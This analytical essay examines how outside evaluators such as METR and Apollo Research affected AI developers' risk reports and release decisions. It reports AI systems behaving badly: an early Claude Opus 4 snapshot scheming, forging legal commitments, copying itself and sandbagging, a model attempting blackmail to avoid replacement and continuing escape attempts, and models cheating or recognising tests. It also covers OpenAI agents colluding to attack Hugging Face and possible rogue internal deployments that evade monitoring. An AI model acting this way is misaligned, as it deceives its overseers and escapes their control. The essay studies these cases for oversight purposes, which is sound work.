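METR has tested more models than its list of reports suggests. The list has no reports on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, and counting those three tests would raise the total from twelve to fifteen. Readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of what METR found in those models. In late 2025, METR also measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and directed readers to a dashboard for the data.

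Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also gives external testers different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It writes that the testers' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't identify any decision that would have gone differently without them. Their influence might have ranged anywhere from persuading Anthropic to postpone a launch to supplying one paragraph in a briefing.

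Published reports might omit some of an evaluator's influence because the developer fixed the problem during testing. Suppose an evaluator tells Halden on the third day of a test that the snapshot deletes files it was told to keep. Halden trains the model further and sends a better snapshot, and the final report covers only that one. The public would then read about a clean result without learning that the evaluator had helped fix the model. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

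Testing a model before its release can also miss what the company is doing with models it hasn't released. On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on the review from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which METR had tested for ten business days, during those eleven weeks.

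METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR said its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

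The November estimate does not directly contradict what Anthropic wrote in September. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, which is short of the doubling that Anthropic said its measures did not show. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Judging whether Anthropic had reached that threshold in September depends partly on data from unreleased models, which API access to Opus 5.5 could not provide.

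After its first Frontier Risk Report in the spring, METR wrote that, at least for misalignment risks, periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising than assessments of a single model at release.

The longer review also left the public with incomplete evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

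## Advice against deployment: the case of Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. METR's findings, by contrast, had mostly supported developers' planned releases. Anthropic released the finished model on May 22, 2025, and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

### What Apollo tested and found

Anthropic was conducting its first broad alignment assessment, a search for problems such as hidden goals and deception. It hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots and gave it an early snapshot of the model. Neither organization has published the date of the tests. A transcript Apollo later released is dated April 29, about three weeks before the launch, but Apollo generates believable dates for its scenarios, so this is only weak evidence of when the tests took place.

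Apollo tests for in-context scheming, in which a model schemes toward a goal it picks up from its instructions and files during the test. In one scenario, the model can access the server where a successor is about to replace it, and may copy itself over the successor. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes how Apollo varies the pressure on the model. With a "strong goal nudge", Apollo tells the model to achieve a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and adds that nothing else matters. With no nudge, Apollo states the goal without that emphasis. In one task, it gives the model no goal at all.

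The early snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It took more initiative than earlier models in undermining its developers, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked what it had done. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when it discovered that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

In the most extreme transcript, the model was trying to commit a fictional farming company to better animal welfare. It forged a legal commitment with invented signatures and a $5 billion penalty for reversal, drafted a fake press release, made hidden copies of itself and wrote scripts to restore its settings if anyone changed them. The scripts contained errors and would probably have failed. Apollo saw weaker versions of this behavior in several other transcripts, including, to its surprise, a few without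 the nudge.

Apollo advised against deployment because the snapshot schemed and deceived "at such high rates" in situations where deception would help it reach its goal. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, and the snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude Sonnet models at sabotaging other AI models.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It attributed them mostly to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user types a question. In Anthropic's simulations, candidate models told to act as a dark web shopping assistant would order fentanyl and search for weapons-grade nuclear material.

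While investigating this obedience, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a dataset out of the model's fine-tuning. No other fine-tuning dataset contained harmful system prompts, so the model had not been trained on examples of how to handle them. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely mitigated the problem. Anthropic, however, wrote that it did not think the missing data was the only cause and that it had needed several different changes to the training.

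The changes greatly reduced the behavior they targeted. Early snapshots nearly always complied when Anthropic asked them to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

At launch, Anthropic did not have Apollo's results for the final model. It relied mainly on an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior from another. The auditor held 414 conversations with the final model, based on 207 written instructions. Some of the instructions created opportunities to evade safeguards, much as Apollo's scenarios do. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored the conversations for deception, self-preservation and eight other traits. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that the final model would behave "roughly in line with other deployed models" in scenarios like Apollo's.

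The final model still behaved badly in some extreme tests. In one, it read company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The model also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed an earlier copy of itself had started one. Anthropic had added training against this very late, and the behavior largely remained at release. Anthropic judged that the final model's concerning behavior did not amount to a major new risk, partly because the model generally preferred safe behavior and was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own.

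### The stronger safeguards had another cause

Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. These require stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the model's weights than Anthropic had applied to its earlier models. Fortune covered the safeguards and Apollo's advice in the same article, so a reader could easily assume that the safeguards were a response to the advice.

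The system card gives a different reason for adopting ASL-3, which applies to models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model's results on biological tests were worrying enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out, so it adopted ASL-3 as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, scored lower on those tests and stayed at ASL-2.

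Outsiders did contribute to that decision. Several external experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested. The US and UK government institutes also tested it for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. Apollo's findings on deception don't appear in Anthropic's explanation of the decision, and Apollo wrote afterwards that it hadn't known which safety level the model would have.

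The ASL-3 protections were also poorly suited to Apollo's main concern. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop a coding agent from lying to its user. Better security might help prevent a model from copying its weights elsewhere, and Anthropic cited its security as a reason not to worry much about escape attempts, but it had adopted these safeguards for other reasons.

### The dispute over retesting

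One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post published on the day of the release, praised the system card overall but called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final tests after receiving such advice from it. The reader thought other companies were far worse because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions.

The criticism has some merit. Anthropic's explanation for the deception was plausible but still a hypothesis, and rerunning Apollo's tests would have tested it directly. Anthropic's own audit was also a little less independent of the training than Apollo's tests would have been, because Anthropic had used a small number of prompts from its auditing work to train bad behavior out of the model. It thought this was unlikely to distort the final results much, and it added new audit instructions as a precaution.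 A glaring fault can also hide subtler ones, and an evaluator who has seen only the broken snapshot has had little chance to look for them.

The system card gives no reason for not bringing Apollo back before the launch. It relies on Anthropic's own testing to address the concern. Anthropic could also point out that Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable of catastrophe, so the harm from being wrong was limited. That seems a fair defense for Opus 4, but it would be a bad precedent for a more capable model.

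Apollo later tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison with the early snapshot on June 19, four weeks after the launch. Across seven tasks without the strong nudge, the rate of scheming had roughly halved, a statistically significant drop. Scheming fell on five of the tasks and rose on one. With the strong nudge, it fell on four and rose on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

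These results only partly support Anthropic's prediction. Even without the nudge, the released model schemed more than every Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested, so "roughly in line with other deployed models" was somewhat generous, at least compared with Anthropic's own models. The results also don't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it deferred too much to its system prompt, one might expect the biggest improvement with the most forceful prompt, but Apollo found no significant change there. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained the model to resist openly harmful instructions, whereas Apollo's prompts mostly gave it a respectable goal and told it to care about nothing else.

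Anthropic revised the system card in July and September 2025. The changelog for those revisions lists a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected numbers for a coding test, but no results from Apollo. So someone who reads only the card could still believe that Apollo never checked the final model.

### Did the warning change anything?

On the optimistic reading, the system worked, because Apollo advised against deploying a flawed snapshot and Anthropic released a better model instead. The improvement can be traced because Apollo ran the same tests on both versions.

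However, Anthropic was still training Opus 4 and would probably never have released this snapshot, whatever Apollo said. A better test of Apollo's influence is whether the released model would have been worse without its report.

Anthropic's account suggests that the outcome would have been much the same without the outside advice. Its staff had already seen similar behavior. Their own tests also showed very clearly that the model obeyed harmful prompts, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks, and they found the missing dataset while investigating this problem.

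On the public evidence, Anthropic's own testing explains the improvement in the model better than Apollo's report does. The system card does not describe a repair to anything that only Apollo had raised. This account comes from Anthropic, which might prefer readers to think that it found its own faults, but a company that wanted to look responsive could just as easily have credited Apollo with the fix. Apollo's report may still have made the fix more urgent, or helped staff who wanted more time for it.

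The effect on disclosure is much clearer. Anthropic published Apollo's findings and advice and attributed them to Apollo. Customers learned that an outside group had found the early model unfit to deploy, which they could not have learned from Anthropic's tests alone. This is an acknowledged change to what Anthropic told the public, though it came only on launch day.

It is hardest to tell whether Anthropic followed the advice against internal deployment. Its employees used the model for ordinary work before the launch, and Anthropic studied pilot use of an "intermediate snapshot". But Anthropic did not say whether anyone used the snapshot that Apollo tested, or whether it restricted that snapshot after hearing from Apollo.

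Apollo Research was later unsure whether its advice had been adequate or overly cautious, because it hadn't known how Anthropic trained the model or what protections the company would add. It also found it hard to predict real behavior from artificial scenarios. It described the advice as a "soft recommendation" pending further investigation and safety training, and said that people had sometimes misunderstood it. Apollo thought it would have been better to warn that ordinary users were likely to encounter deception, and to recommend that Anthropic find the cause and train the model further before deploying it.

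Anthropic investigated the cause and trained the model further, so it largely followed the reworded advice, although it might have done so anyway. The new wording is also more useful to a developer because it gives the engineers something to do.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing verdict

Apollo Research also set out to assess the alignment risks of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, on February 5, 2026. Apollo had access to a checkpoint of the model, but *Scheming research*, which lists the model evaluations Apollo has contributed to developers' system cards, says, "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6."

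The entry doesn't give a reason. The model reportedly recognized tests so often that Apollo could learn little from its behavior. That would fit the trend in Apollo's results. In its spring 2025 tests, fewer than 1% of transcripts showed a model noticing the test and acting on it, although Apollo had checked only superficially and could read only some models' reasoning. By September 2025, it was reporting "strong evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) includes evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigated.

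Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was probably better than issuing a clean result it didn't believe. Anthropic still released Opus 4.6, just as it had released Opus 4 without Apollo's results on the final version.

After publishing Apollo's harshest finding, Anthropic hired Apollo for Sonnet 4.5 and gave it access to Opus 4.6. At least one evaluator has therefore advised a developer against deploying a model without immediately losing access. Apollo's list, which runs to July 2026, includes no Anthropic models after Opus 4.6. It gives no reason for this, and there are many possible reasons besides retaliation.

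The Opus 4 case can't show how often developers follow advice against deployment, because there is no similar case to compare it with. None of the other fifteen entries on Apollo's list mentions such advice, but that is weak evidence that Apollo never gave any, since the short entry for Opus 4 leaves the advice out too. Apollo's warning about Opus 4 also concerned an unfinished model with a fault that Anthropic already wanted to fix. A much harder test would be a warning about a finished model, a few days before an announced launch, over a fault that the developer's own staff had missed.

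## Outside reviews of risk reports: what was rewritten

About three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it asked METR to review a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR has since reviewed three more of Anthropic's risk arguments. These reviews are some of the best public evidence of what evaluators change, because METR and Anthropic worked through dated versions of the same text.

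### How the reviews work

Anthropic gives METR its report, sometimes with passages it will redact from the public version, and answers METR's questions in private. METR sends its objections, Anthropic revises the report, and METR publishes a review. A revision that matches an objection can be traced to it, as with Halden's edit to its sentence about concealed actions.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in the three reviews it published between October 2025 and May 2026.

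Counting the objections that disappear between versions is a rough measure of influence. Anthropic sometimes settled an objection by giving METR information privately, without changing the public text. METR may also reconsider an objection. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed both sabotage reports, so it may have prompted some of the revisions that match METR's objections.

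### The pilot report and a corrected answer

Anthropic described the first report as practice for obligations its Responsible Scaling Policy might impose later, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a forum post announcing the report. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

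In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on October 28, 2025, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was about hidden reasoning. A model probably has to think visibly to plan a complicated sabotage, but it might be able to avoid mentioning a bad goal without visible thinking. Training could make this avoidance something like an instinct, and Anthropic's tests might then miss the goal.

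METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other misbehavior in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

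This correction is hard to explain without METR, whose question prompted the investigation that changed what Anthropic believed about its own training. The account comes from METR, but Anthropic read it before publication and didn't modify it. METR also tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

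METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final one. Anthropic probably addressed more issues than the drop of 11 suggests, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had fixed others that METR raised only in conversation. But METR gave only totals for the earlier version, so readers can't match most of the issues that were dropped to a change in the report.

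One of the changes that readers can match to a METR recommendation is small. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had redacted about the differences in capability between its models. In response, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used to train Opus 4, but the report did not include the estimate.

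### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

In March 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the objections it had dropped. Anthropic had sent METR the report on February 11, six days after releasing the model. METR returned a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed.

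According to the later version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR removed two significant and six minor issues because of Anthropic's revisions. The revisions also allowed METR to delete another issue that private correspondence had already resolved.

The clearest improvement was to Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The February text dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for scoring well on tasks. METR objected that dangerous goals might also arise earlier, while the model learns from text or from examples of good answers. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and changed its verdict on the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree", the only one of its fifteen verdicts to change.

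METR had also raised a significant objection that Anthropic hadn't made clear, preferably with testable predictions, what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR dropped that objection, but in the March version it still complained that there were relatively few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic seems to have fixed the passages METR cited but not the wider problem.

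Most of METR's main objections remained. It thought evaluation awareness weakened the results of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. It also pointed to misbehavior outside those tests. While measuring time horizons, METR had found cheating in 19 runs of Opus 4.6 and five of Opus 4.5, though it had searched for cheating differently for each model. Anthropic would have had to run better tests, not just rewrite the report, to answer these objections.

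Anthropic's private answers also made METR less worried. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether training environments might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had then checked that these didn't look worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor, which was reasonable, but it relied on information that Anthropic had not put in the report.

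METR's wording also changed between the versions. In its review of the February text, METR considered the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "significant enough" that the older model's good behavior was not strong evidence about the newer one. In March, it called them "plausibly significant enough". METR may have changed the wording because Anthropic had partly answered the objection, or to protect confidential information. During Anthropic's publication review, METR rephrased one minor issue about these differences to reveal less of what it had learned.

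Another weakness of the public comparison is that readers did not yet have the revised text when METR (2026) published the two reviews. METR had seen a real revision, the March 3 document, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's review, published on May 8, 2026, is the best example of what a review can and can't do. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that a model that can do scientists' work could speed up dangerous research in weapons, hacking or AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe this way.

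Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, which it treated as an early proxy for other fields.

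At first, five of the 16 gave more worrying answers. Three said the replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought Anthropic should instead have reported one missing answer and fifteen employees who, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR itself had earlier misunderstood the result, writing in its March review that all five had changed their answers to no.

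The public could not have found this factual error, but it mattered less to the risk estimate than the answers Anthropic let employees choose from. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have picked "unlikely". Anthropic could then have accurately reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though almost nobody would call a 40% chance very low.

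The table lists all the issues METR raised. The second column shows what happened to each one, according to the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| METR's objection | Updated review | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Removed | Significant |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to scaffolding | Removed | Minor |
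| The lowest answer covered every chance from 0% to 50% | Kept | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Kept | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Kept | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Kept | Significant |
| Contacting only employees with worrying answers could bias the result | Kept | Minor |
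| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Kept | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Kept | Minor |

METR removed two of its nine issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary of the survey and add the word "modest". Both corrections would make the report more accurate. Without "modest", readers might think employees had ruled out a replacement even with major improvements to the software. But both are small changes to the wording. To deal with most of the other seven issues, Anthropic would have needed a better survey, new evidence or a better argument.

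These corrections are also weaker evidence of influence than those in March. METR had read Anthropic's revised sabotage report before it wrote the second version of its review then, but in May it updated its review to reflect changes it anticipated. It told readers to rely on the original.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own evaluations, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research.

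This is a sensible way to judge whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous in May, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its conclusion in February, before there was evidence from months of public use. If a developer relied on a similar survey for a model that could automate research, it might discover the mistake only after starting to use the model.

METR published its review nine weeks after receiving Anthropic's private material on March 6. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report section nor the review covered.

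### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In May, METR warned that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. Anthropic addressed the speed of its own research in its next risk report, published in mid-August 2026. This fits METR's objection, but Anthropic also had its own reason to discuss speed, because its policy sets a threshold for stronger measures at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

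In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same assessment. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, noted that the company did so with less conviction than before.

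The private version expressed more uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

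Anthropic's estimate was just below two, with a plausible chance that the true figure was above two, so the company may already have crossed the threshold. Its public wording was defensible as a report of its best guess, but it left out this possibility, which mattered most to anyone checking the company against its policy. Readers of the public version would reasonably have thought that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

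Readers had only that wording for almost twelve weeks, until METR published its assessment on November 5 with its own estimate of about two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting the discrepancy become public. Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. He didn't mention the August wording or say that Anthropic would correct it. This review added to what the public knew, but unlike in March, there was no revised report to compare with the original.

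### Changes beyond the text

METR's reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came too late to affect either model's release. They could only affect Anthropic's later models, its safeguards or the way it gathers evidence.

METR's recommendations give readers specific changes to look for. In a March review, it urged Anthropic to raise its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. It also recommended attacking the monitoring to look for weaknesses. METR published the results of such a test on Anthropic's internal monitoring on March 26, two weeks after the review. METR had probably arranged the test before the review came out, so the recommendation is unlikely to have caused it.

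In May METR advised Anthropic to report more leading indicators of AI progress, and by August the private report contained figures that METR could use to calculate the speed-up. But Anthropic was already monitoring its models for signs of acceleration when it wrote the February report. The advice may have encouraged Anthropic to develop these measures, or Anthropic may have continued work it had already planned.

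McCandlish also promised new safety and security measures in November, so they are at most a coincident change. He gave AI's continuing rapid progress as the reason and did not credit METR.

A review of a developer's methods might be more likely to change what the developer does, because the reviewer can recommend a different test rather than different wording. METR did one such review for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, and published a summary on October 23, 2025. METR's list of its work does not include how many recommendations OpenAI accepted or refused. That count would be better evidence than a falling number of objections, particularly if it separated changes to the tests from changes to the text.

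The pilot review is still the strongest candidate for a review that changed what a developer did. Anthropic had to investigate its own training to answer METR's question about pressure on the chain of thought, and it later explained in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had addressed such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps to do so in future models. If Anthropic took those steps because of the review, METR influenced how Anthropic trains its models, which matters much more than a corrected sentence in a report. But METR reported only that Anthropic had suggested the steps, and Anthropic's own researchers may have wanted to take them anyway.

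## Investigations with inside access: what followed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mainly on the company's own account. In three investigations in 2026, METR had access to more, including unreleased models, internal data and the records of a real attack. Two of the companies it investigated, OpenAI and Anthropic, also paused or delayed training that year. Both decisions became public before METR published the findings that might seem to explain them, so any influence METR had on them must have come before publication and in private.

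### Four companies and the risk of rogue deployments

The first investigation, for the Frontier Risk Report, covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also told METR what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests, wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote one public report about all four.

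METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. An agent with the means and motive to take a harmful action would still fail if the company's safeguards caught it.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have made one highly robust, so a company that looked hard enough could probably have shut it down. METR expected shutting one down to become substantially harder within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

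METR's summary of the report does not mention any practice that a company changed. The only changes it describes are to the report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

An industry-wide finding gives engineers few specific problems to fix. The private reports may have been more specific, and a company could have improved its monitoring in response without telling anyone. METR also let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after an unwelcome finding.

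METR admitted that its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have been necessary to get all four companies to take part, but it gave up a possible way to influence them. A company that came last in a public comparison would have a reason to catch up, whereas one that reads about "internal agents" in general can assume that the problem is mostly at other companies. One reader of the summary thought METR's admissions showed that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

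The pilot may have affected access more than safeguards. OpenAI updated its answers to the pilot's questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and in August Anthropic gave METR far more data than the pilot had required. Both companies may have found the pilot useful, or at least tolerable, but neither has said this was why they continued.

In July, four months after the assessment period, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was not quite the rogue deployment METR had described, because the agents started out in an evaluation OpenAI had authorized, but they did work together in ways nobody had permitted. If OpenAI strengthened its controls after the pilot, the changes were not enough to prevent the attack.

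### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published that report on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood Research published theirs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents who exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them rather than steal the answers.

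If the only fault lay in the test environment, OpenAI could build a more secure one and continue training. But if training had taught the agents to pursue a score by any means they could find, a more secure environment might contain the next attempt, but the agents would still be inclined to make it. OpenAI would then have a reason to stop and reconsider its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI did pause some of that training, but it announced the pause on August 18, eight days before METR and Redwood published their reports, so the published reports can't have prompted it. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* also reports that OpenAI paused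 training after the hack because of safety concerns.

METR could still have influenced the decision in private. It called its investigation brief, but it had to study the behavior of about 1,200 agents, so it was probably in contact with OpenAI for some time before August 26, and quite possibly by August 18. An evaluator's question can matter before the evaluator has any findings, as METR's question to Anthropic about the chain of thought did. METR or Redwood might have asked OpenAI a similar question about how it trained these agents.

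But OpenAI had plenty of reason to pause without outside investigators. By July 20, four weeks before it announced the pause, it knew that its agents had probably broken into another company. It also had its own records of what the agents did. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't deal with it quietly. Most companies in that position would probably have stopped something, whether or not they had invited investigators in. METR could have influenced the decision if it was in contact with OpenAI before August 18, but showing that it did would require a recommendation from that period or an account from someone present for the decision.

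The investigators may have had more effect on when the pause ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to August 28, two days after the three reports came out. OpenAI may have waited for the outside findings before resuming, in which case METR and Redwood affected the length of the pause. It may equally have finished its new safeguards that week and wanted to publish everything about the incident before restarting. Because the dates fit both explanations, the restart is at most a coincident change.

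OpenAI also gave outsiders more access afterwards, or at least outsiders reported on more of it. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee described spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. The hack would have given OpenAI a good reason to want such a test, whatever METR and Redwood concluded about it.

### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

METR began its third investigation, at Anthropic, on August 12, before it had published on Hugging Face. Over eleven weeks, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down.

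According to METR's description of its access, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, counts of the code its staff produced, and internal surveys. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand. It also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

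METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, which can also speed up progress, did not explain the acceleration.

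That share matters because the threshold in Anthropic's policy covers only acceleration caused by AI. With an 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.4 times the earlier rate at the low end of the confidence interval and 2.4 times at the high end. So the benchmark data can't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, even if the 80% is treated as exact, which METR did not do.

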